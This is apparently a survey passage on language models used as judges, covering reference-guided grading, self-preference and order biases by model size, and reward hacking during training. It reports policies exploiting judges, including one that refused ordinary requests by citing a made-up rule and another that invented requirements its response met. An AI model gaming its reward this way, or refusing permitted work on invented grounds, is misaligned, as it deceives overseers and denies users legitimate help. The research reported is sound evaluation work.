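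Proofs are harder to check than final answers because two valid proofs may have no steps in common. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

Researchers who grade proofs often write rules for alternative solutions. The grading prompt in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) states that the reference is "not necessarily the only valid solution" and tells the judge to match each step of a different method to the rubric item with the same logical role. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses the same policy to grade a small model's proofs. *RefGrader* (2025) has stricter rules. An alternative step must not contradict key facts in the reference, and it earns nothing if its justification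 is incomplete. The second rule could penalize an unfamiliar method more than a familiar one with the same gap.

### The reference as a guide or as a template

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of telling a judge to use a reference. In the RefEval prompt, they asked which response follows the instruction better, and told the judge to check facts against the reference and consider why the reference succeeds. In the RefMatch prompt, they asked which response is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

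The tests covered 11 open models on five sets of human preferences, with references written by GPT-4o. They also covered GPT-4o itself, using its own references.

| Average accuracy (%) | 11 open models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Reference with little guidance | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| RefMatch (similarity) | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| RefEval (guide) | 79.1 | 87.6 |

Just adding a reference to the prompt made little difference. For the weaker judges, choosing the response most similar to the reference worked almost as well as using the reference for guidance, probably because responses that resembled GPT-4o's answer were usually better. GPT-4o could already judge most pairs, and asking it to match the reference made it less accurate than it was without one. Anchoring could explain this drop, although GPT-4o's own references may also have repeated its mistakes.

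RefEval only partly removes the judge's pull toward responses that resemble the reference, because its prompt also has the judge consider how closely each response matches the reference and discourages content that goes beyond it. This may help against padding, but it could penalize a response for a correct and useful point that the reference left out.

The quality of the reference matters too. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 83.2% on four of the datasets without a reference, 83.4% with references from a weak 7B model and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. In another test, an expert corrected 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the responses, and GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But Shi and colleagues had chosen cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so its score could hardly have fallen.

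References also made the 11 judges agree with one another more often (81.4% of the time, up from 76.6%). Some of the increase comes from better accuracy, but judges that share a reference can also share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

### Training with references

Shi and colleagues then used references to train two policies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each policy first learned to imitate about 60,000 reference answers from DeepSeek-V3. It then wrote five responses to each instruction, and a judge or a formula picked the best and worst for training with DPO. In the two rows labelled "own verdicts", the policy judged its own responses. AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

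| Policy's score | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Shared words and word pairs (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Own verdicts, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own verdicts, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
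| ArmoRM (scalar reward model) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Rewarding similarity to the reference with either formula produced worse policies than using a judge with no reference. Using a judge that took the reference as a guide produced policies about as good as those trained with a reward model. The policies already wrote somewhat like DeepSeek-V3 after the first stage, so they may have had little more to learn from being rewarded for resembling it.

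The researchers did not train a policy with RefMatch, so the results don't show whether a language-model judge scoring similarity would do as badly as the formulas. Other language models also scored both benchmarks, and any preference for DeepSeek-V3's style would favour these policies.

The advantage of judging with a reference was clearest in coding and mathematics, where a reference often contains a result the judge can check. The Qwen policy gained less from references on creative tasks, which have many good answers.

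### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge that neglects the reference makes the reverse mistake. Suppose the reference answer is that 1900 was a leap year, and the task is to mark whether responses agree with it. The response "Yes, it was" should pass, but a judge may fail it because, under the century rule, 1900 was not a leap year.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 3,450 factual questions from four sets. Each question had its original reference and a false replacement, and GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence response to match each. Pairing each reference with each response gives four combinations. The judge should mark the response correct in the two where it matches the reference and incorrect in the other two.

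The false references came mainly from two kinds of swap. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, a question about how many campuses the University of California has was given the answer 126 instead of 10. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers, when the original answer was volcanoes.

The table averages the results for eight of the 13 judges over the four datasets. The last two columns are for random swaps only.

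| | Accuracy lost, random swap (points) | Accuracy lost, plausible swap (points) | Accepts the response that matches the false reference (%) | Rejects the response that contradicts it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 13.6 | 30 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 52 | 91 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.2 | 4.6 | 55 | 73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.8 | 5.4 | 50 | 96 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 17.1 | 3.1 | 96 | 66 |
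| Qwen3-30B | 29.9 | 7.0 | 48 | 90 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 6.7 | 1.4 | 97 | 86 |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99 | 94 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that all judges lose substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 lost only two points even on random swaps. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B also lost far less than the ordinary version.

Thinking also changed the type of error. Most judges that gave a verdict without reasoning rejected responses that matched the false reference. The thinking Qwen models accepted those, but they also accepted many true responses that contradicted the reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B did this 76% of the time with thinking and 9% without it. Its own knowledge still overrode the reference, but with thinking this made it too lenient.

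Two further tests support the view that the judge's own beliefs cause the problem. Replacing the reference with the judge's own answer almost eliminated the loss. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a judge's memory is less reliable.

Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. An instruction to rely solely on the reference cut its average loss on random swaps from 36.5 points to 24.2, and worked examples cut it to 34.2. Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 39.3, although the same prompt lowered the loss on plausible swaps from 13.6 points to 7.6. In one trace, for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, both the reference and the response name Bing Russell, an actor. GPT-4o identifies the reference as wrong, gives the answer as Shere Khan, and marks the response incorrect.

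Asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse on random swaps, while the Qwen3 models trained to reason did better than their ordinary versions. The Qwen versions also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

A judge that ignores an incorrect reference in a dataset may reach the right verdict. Few developers would want a judge to accept a reference giving the number of University of California campuses as 126. Ignoring the reference is most dangerous when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. Plausible swaps are closer to that case, and the losses from them were much smaller.

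### Grading against its own answer

When no reference is available, a judge can write one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models answer questions and then grade other models' responses, using their own answers as references. The prompt also required the judge to solve each question again before deciding.

In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The judge correctly gets 17 on its own, so it can reject a response that says 11. If the judge had forgotten the pie, its reference answer would be 22, and it would tend to reject the correct answer and accept a response that made the same mistake.

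A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the judge only checks whether a response matches its own answer, and that its errors are independent of the other model's. Let g be the probability that its answer is right, c the probability that the response is right, and s the probability that two wrong answers are the same. The judge's accuracy is then

g + (1 − g)(1 − c)(1 − s)

When c is 0.6 and s is 0.3, accuracy is 93% if the judge answers 90% of questions correctly, but only 64% if it answers half correctly. In the second case, it rejects half of all correct responses.

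The results fit this pattern. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ between datasets.

In the same study, a judge's success at answering a question was more closely related to its success at grading responses to it when the judge's own answer was the reference. The average correlation rose by about 0.35, after allowing for whether the response was right. This makes it easier to predict which model will judge well, but a judge's gaps in knowledge also affect its verdicts more directly.

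Shi and colleagues' results suggest that references help judges only slightly on open-ended instructions. With the same prompt, their 11 open models averaged 72.3% without a reference, 73.3% with references the models wrote themselves and 74.0% with references from GPT-4o.

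## How judge size and capability change the biases

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable judges are less biased. In principle they should be, because a judge that can answer a question itself has less need to rely on a response's length, layout or tone. The findings vary partly because "more capable" can mean that a judge has more parameters than another model in its family, is a newer release, or scores higher on tests of judging accuracy. These often go together, but a bias can fall with one and rise with another.

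### CALM and its six judges

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, the benchmark that Lukassen and colleagues later used to test typed decision models. The 2024 study tested six models for 12 biases. Claude 3.5 did best on six biases, and each of the other five models did best on at least one. The table shows how often three OpenAI models, from oldest to newest, kept their verdicts after a change.

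| Verdicts unchanged (%) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 56.6 | 81.8 | 77.6 |
| Length | 90.0 | 91.5 | 97.7 |
| Majority opinion | 68.8 | 63.8 | 79.1 |
| Emotional tone | 80.4 | 65.3 | 69.9 |

GPT-4o was steadier than ChatGPT on the order, majority and length tests, but ChatGPT was the steadiest of all six models on emotional tone. Chance explains some of the changes in the order and majority tests, because repeating an unaltered prompt from their dataset changed 7.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 14.4% of GPT-4 Turbo's. On the dataset for length and tone, repetition changed at most 1% of these models' verdicts, so ChatGPT's lead on tone is probably real.

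### Accuracy in larger scalar and generative judges

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges of different sizes on seven sets of preferences. The generative judges in the table reason before giving a verdict, and RM-NLHF is the paper's own judge.

| Average accuracy (%) | 7B or 8B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar models | 65.7 to 68.7 | – | 71.8 |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 | – |
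| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 | – |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 | – |
| Reasoning model without judge training | 52.1 | 66.7 | – |

(The paper gives 64.8% for the smaller RM-NLHF judge, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

Scalar models scored highest at the smallest size, but the 70B scalar model was only three points better than the best 8B one. The trained generative judges gained 10 to 13 points between 7B and 32B. The paper concludes that generative judges benefit more from size.

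This comparison is fairer to the generative judges than to the scalar ones, because each generative judge comes in two sizes trained the same way, while the 8B and 70B scalar models are separate releases. The Skywork-V2 series also showed that better data can improve scalar models without any increase in size. The 70B scalar model still beat two of the three 32B generative judges.

Much of the generative judges' gain probably comes from their base models. Before either was trained to judge, the 32B reasoning model scored 14.6 points higher than the 7B version, which was close to chance on several test sets.

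These figures measure accuracy, not bias, and a gain in accuracy doesn't reveal which biases have changed.

### Results by direction of change

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured order and length bias in 21 prompted judges on MT-Bench. To measure order bias, they showed each pair of responses in both orders and calculated how far the share of verdicts for the response shown first was from one half. A value of 0.08 means the judge picked the response shown first 58% or 42% of the time. To measure length bias, they calculated the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses.

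*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability a judge gives to its own response when the other response is better. As a control, the paper subtracts the probability the judge gives to an equally unsuccessful response from a different model.

The table combines their results with the padding test from *Judging the Judges* and the formatting test from JudgeBiasBench. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, so "larger" is based on how the companies position them.

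| Direction | Bias | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Order | Larger: Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro | 0.125 to 0.002 |
| Falls | Order | Newer: GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4-mini | 0.050 to 0.013 |
| Falls | Own worse responses, no control | Larger: Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | 49.8% to 22.3% |
| Little change | Order | Larger: GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o | 0.047 to 0.045 |
| Little change | Length, correlation | Newer: GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | 0.003 to 0.002 |
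| Little change | Formatting | More accurate: Qwen3-8B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 22% for both |
| Rises | Order | Larger: GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5.4 | 0.013 to 0.083 |
| Rises | Order | Newer: GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | 0.045 to 0.083 |
| Rises | Length, padded answers | Larger: Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro | +0.24 to +0.40 |
| Rises | Own worse responses, with control | Larger: Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | −0.2 to +11.9 points |
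| Rises | Own worse responses, with control | Newer: Llama 3.1 70B to 3.3 70B | +7.3 to +23.3 points |

### Order, length and formatting

Order bias has no consistent relation to size or age. The larger Gemini 2.5 model had almost none, while the larger GPT-5.4 model had far more than the smaller one. GPT-5.4 was also more biased than the older GPT-4o, though it was more accurate on JudgeBench (81.2% against 66.7%). Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have an order bias below 0.05 because they are built to reason, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

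A judge's accuracy predicts its order bias better than its age does, but still only weakly. In the published figures for the 21 judges, the correlation between accuracy on JudgeBench and order bias is −0.46, or −0.33 without Qwen3-8B, which had by far the most order bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found a much stronger link, but it counted every verdict that changed after a swap, including those that changed because the judge was guessing.

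Rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal order bias. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on repeated runs more than 95% of the time, yet they had the strongest order bias of the 21 judges.

All 21 correlations with length were below 0.011, and Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small. But two of the judges with very low correlations, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, strongly preferred padded answers in *Judging the Judges*. The MT-Bench responses differ in quality as well as length, so a low correlation there doesn't rule out a preference for padding.

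The padding results vary more by model family than by size, and the gap between the two Gemini 2.5 models could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o tended to penalize filler, but they still gave credit for completeness when the other answer had been cut short.

Norman and colleagues did not test formatting. In JudgeBiasBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted length bias much better than Qwen3-8B, but the two were about equal on formatting. So a judge can be much better than another on one surface bias and no better on a second. The two models come from different companies, so this comparison isn't a test of size.

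Size doesn't reliably help reference-guided judges either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some mid-sized judges were fooled less often by empty answers than larger ones were.

### Preference for the judge's own responses

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how a judge's size affects its self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compare their own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B on AlpacaEval questions. They measured self-preference as the win rate each Qwen model gave its own responses minus the win rate a panel of three other models gave those responses. The difference was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model, so they recommend larger judges.

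*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers to measure how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and another model's is right. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B did so 57.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B did so 86.2% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the rate was 53.7% for the smaller model and 73.5% for the larger one.

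The 72B model was still a much more reliable judge overall than the 3B model. When exactly one of the two MATH500 answers was right, it picked that answer 92.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the 3B model. It rarely answered incorrectly itself, so it had few chances to choose its own wrong answer. The 86.2% rate at which it did so is an equally weighted average over seven opponents. It always chose its own wrong answer against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

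Both results could arise without any self-preference. In the first study, a 0.5B model seldom writes a better response than a 70B one. If it deserves to win 5% of comparisons but judges by guessing, it will pick its own response 50% of the time, which looks like a bias of 45 points. In the second study, a large model gets only the hardest problems wrong, and on those problems it may struggle to recognize a correct answer from any model.

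Roytburg and colleagues use a control that addresses both objections. They start with a comparison that the judge's own response lost, according to the correct answer or a panel of other models. They then replace that response with another model's losing response to the same question and have the judge compare again. A judge that is only guessing or confused will treat both losing responses alike. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval.

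| Probability given to the worse response (%) | Judge's own | Another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 32.7 | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

The smallest judge performed close to chance, whoever wrote the response. The 32B judge gave its own losing responses less than half the probability that the smallest judge gave to its own, but still twice what it gave to other models' losing responses. Larger judges therefore made fewer errors in their own favor, but a larger share of the remaining error was specific to their own text.

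Self-preference also grew with size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for the 72B version. The trend was less regular in mathematics and code, and the 72B model had only 20 usable examples in mathematics. Llama models showed no self-preference in mathematics at any size. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B had about three times the self-preference of Llama 3.1 70B, so the bias can grow between releases of the same size.

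The control has a weakness, because two losing responses may not be equally bad. If a 32B model loses narrowly where another model loses badly, a fair judge would give the 32B model's response more credit. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models with similar overall accuracy and got consistent results, which makes differences in response quality a less likely explanation.

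*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a similar pattern with reading questions. Stronger models overestimated how often their own answers beat other models' answers, while weaker ones underestimated it. Only the three larger judges clearly tended to prefer their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their control, self-preference remained in Llama 4 Scout but not in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

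### Why a capable judge might be more biased

One possible reason is that a capable judge relies on its own answer, so it tends to accept responses that agree with that answer and reject those that don't, even when the answer is wrong. The results of Chen, Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. They also found that reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem but did not remove the effect of size. Among Qwen models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, the rate of preferring their own wrong answers rose from 17.0% at 7B to 24.0% at 14B and 34.6% at 32B.

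Trust in the final answer can't fully explain self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues limited their control to responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were less precise but consistent with the main analysis, so judges still favored their own version of the mistake. With the control in place, step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

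More capable judges don't always rely more on their own answers over the reference. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 overruled false references far less often than GPT-4o did.

A second explanation is that the judge prefers responses written in a style like its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style. The excess preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. The excess was then 2.1 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the companies' own chat versions, which were trained differently.

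Shared style therefore seems to matter, but these tests had no control for guessing. If DeepSeek-V3's rewriting made the weaker response better, or the shared training made the two models more equal, a judge that guesses would also appear less biased. To explain why self-preference grows in larger judges, style would also have to matter more to them, and the tests don't show that it does.

The third explanation is that a stronger judge detects features that a weak judge may miss, such as a change of tone or an invented citation, and gives them weight. CALM's results for emotional tone fit this explanation, since the oldest model was the least affected.

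Ye and colleagues also asked two judges to look for bias in the prompts. Claude 3.5 identified the appeal to majority opinion 92% of the time. But in the main test, it kept only 61% of its verdicts when the prompt contained such an appeal, the lowest share of the six models. A judge can therefore notice a cue and still be swayed by it. The detection test covered only two strong models, so it can't show whether weaker judges resist some cues because they fail to notice them.

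## Which judges hold up when a model is trained against them

A fixed test scores a judge on responses that researchers collected in advance. During training, the policy shifts toward whatever the judge rewards, so it can produce kinds of responses that the test never contained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns for this reason that accuracy measured on other models' responses may be misleading. *RewardBench 2* concludes that high benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

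### Training against imitations of one judge

Liu and colleagues used a stand-in for human judgment. They treated OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores count as correct. They took this design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their experiment had four steps:

1. The gold-standard judge scored responses from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
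2. Qwen3 models learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned only the scores. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, also learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.
3. The researchers used the judges' scores to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The training judge and the gold-standard judge both scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

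If a policy is exploiting its training judge, the two scores in the last step should move apart.

The policies learned to hack every non-reasoning judge. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the Llama policy for moving away from its original behavior, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested with the 14B judge stopped the hacking.

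The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Policies trained against them kept improving on the gold-standard score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7B reasoning judge only reduced the problem, and the scores of policies trained against it still fell late in training.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, claimed that a rule forbade it, and said that its refusal was correct. The judging prompt already warned about responses written to manipulate the score, and further changes to the prompt did not help the gold-standard judge detect this strategy.

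The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%. Among the established models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher (92.4%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower (89.2%). The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard.

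Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking. The gold-standard judge marked down the policies that had exploited the non-reasoning judges, but the Llama policy exploited the gold-standard judge too.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 fixed examples, using a scale on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then varied how they trained the judges. The table is sorted by agreement.

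| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 8B reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Fell after severe hacking |
| 4B reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell after hacking |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after hacking |
| 8B reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |
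| 14B non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after hacking |

Three judges with agreement of about 86 led to three different outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement of all led to reward hacking, while a 4B judge whose agreement was almost four points lower did not, at least by the gold standard's scores.

Distillation made a large difference. Reasoning judges trained with reinforcement learning alone reached agreement of 85.1 at 4B and 86.0 at 8B, and policies exploited both much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges, so writing a reasoning trace was not enough to prevent exploitation. With an untrained Qwen3-4B reasoning judge, training scores also rose quickly but scores under the gold standard improved little.

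Rubrics written for each prompt by the gold-standard judge raised agreement on the fixed test from 41.7 to 60.9 for an untrained 14B judge, and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained version. They did not help in training, where the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

The policies improved with each increase in the judge's reasoning effort. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. But agreement also rose with reasoning length, and the low-effort judge was trained on about 125,000 examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better judging.

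The same contrast appeared in pairwise judging. An 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs, and a non-reasoning judge agreed on 90.0%. Only the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge declined. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both. It had learned to invent extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's requirements.

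### Why a fixed test misses the exploit

A judge's agreement is an average over the responses in the test, but a policy needs only one kind of response that the judge overrates. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a bad kind of response that makes up one in 1,000. A test of 738 responses has a 48% chance of containing no examples of it:

(1 − 1/1,000)^738 = 0.48

Even if one example appears, it hardly affects the average. But in training, a policy that writes such responses at the same rate will produce about one per step of 1,024 responses. Each high score makes the policy more likely to write another, so a rare error can become its usual behavior.

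Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict which error a policy will exploit first. They multiplied how often the starting policy produces a flaw by how often the judge accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × share with the flaw × share of those accepted

With 256 responses per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A second flaw that appears in 0.4% of responses and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 0.9 times. Testing the judge alone would rank the second flaw as more dangerous, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

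One study trained a small policy on mathematics problems with seven judges that compared its answers with a reference. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. Exposure also separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more. However, this comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because a single accuracy figure for each judge can't distinguish between flaws in the same judge.

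The researchers had to add the flaws to the policy's earlier training data because only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained one. The experiment therefore shows which flaw becomes most common once a policy already produces several, but it doesn't show how soon an ordinary policy would start producing one.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. Under GRPO, a reward is worth more when few responses in the group earn one. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, the advantage of an accepted response is

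√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

In a group of eight responses, the normalized advantage of an accepted response is 2.47 when the judge accepts only that one and 0.54 when it accepts six. On a problem that the policy can rarely solve, a wrong answer that the judge accepts may be the only success in its group and so get the larger advantage. A judge that looks safe on easy prompts may therefore fail on the ones where the policy has most to learn.

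### When better judges are harder to fool

Fixed tests still have some value, especially if they use the policy's own responses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on school mathematics with judges that answered "Yes" or "No" without seeing the correct answer. Before training, Wang measured how well each judge separated the policies' correct solutions from their wrong ones. Judges that did this better were fooled less by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of policy and judge. The 95% interval is −0.94 to −0.14, so the relation is probably real but its strength is uncertain.

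Larger judges held up better within a model family. Wang measured the rise in the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For the smaller policy, this was 98% with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 82% with the 3B version and 37% with the 7B version. Size was less predictive across families, where judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 37% to 85%.

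Even the best judge, the 7B Qwen model, accepted about half of all wrong answers by the end of training. No judge raised either policy's accuracy by more than four points. When Wang instead rewarded the larger policy for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

Requiring several judges to agree doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 policies against their own judgments of mathematics answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A panel that accepted an answer only when judges from three model families agreed still passed 55% of the wrong answers.

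### When the gold standard is another kind of judge

The gold standard in Liu and colleagues' experiment is itself a reasoning judge, and the most successful training judges had learned to imitate its traces. They may also have learned its weaknesses. A policy that exploited such a weakness in the small training judge would then get a higher score from the large gold-standard judge too. This would explain why distillation mattered so much, since judges trained without the traces would have different weaknesses, and the gold standard could detect when a policy exploited them. Shared weaknesses can't fully explain the refusal strategy, which also fooled GPT-4.1.

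Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a gold-standard judge that gives its verdict without reasoning and got nearly the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-32B to predict which of two stories had more votes on Reddit, which it did with 79% accuracy. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, with and without reasoning. At every size from 0.6B to 14B, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories.

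In training, however, the judges without reasoning produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead, measured at each policy's peak, was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five settings, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained without reasoning judges.

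One reasoning judge's accuracy on a fixed test rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy when used to provide rewards.

The gold standard may favor policies trained with judges like itself, so these results don't show that judges without reasoning are safer. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the two sets of stories, it chose those from policies trained with non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy began with the same line.

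In both studies, the kind of judge that resembled the gold standard performed better. The studies also differ in subject, training algorithm and how the reasoning judges learned. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning from verdicts alone, and Liu and colleagues had found that judges trained that way performed badly. A direct test would be to have people rate the policies' responses, or to apply both kinds of gold standard to the same policies.

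*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. Its judges, called verifiers, were given the right answer and checked responses that a program with fixed rules had rejected. Fine-tuning a 1.5B reasoning verifier raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62% and made its approvals more reliable. But after about 450 training steps, a policy trained against it learned to earn rewards with single symbols or meaningless text. That policy's best average on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained against the same verifier without fine-tuning.

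A 3B verifier that gave its verdict directly held up throughout training, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of those based on GPT-4o's checks. This contradicts the idea that reasoning judges are always safer, but the direct verifier was also larger and more accurate. A 0.5B direct verifier offers a closer comparison. It recognized 62% of correct answers, the same share as the fine-tuned reasoning verifier. Attacks using six kinds of worthless answers fooled it at most 0.4% of the time, but fooled the reasoning verifier 11% to 35% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to affect the verdict. The two verifiers were also trained on different data, which could explain some of the gap.

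### Scalar and generative judges as rewards

Neither the direct verifier nor any of Liu and colleagues' judges was a scalar reward model. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scalar and generative judges more directly. They built both kinds from the same 3B and 8B Llama models and trained them on the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative judges also learned from the annotators' written reasons, so they had more information.

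At 3B parameters, the generative judge was clearly better at choosing between responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when it supplied the rewards for training. The table shows the scores of a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasoned before answering.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B scalar | 30.5 | 48.7 | 42.6 |
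| 3B generative, probability of verdict | 31.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
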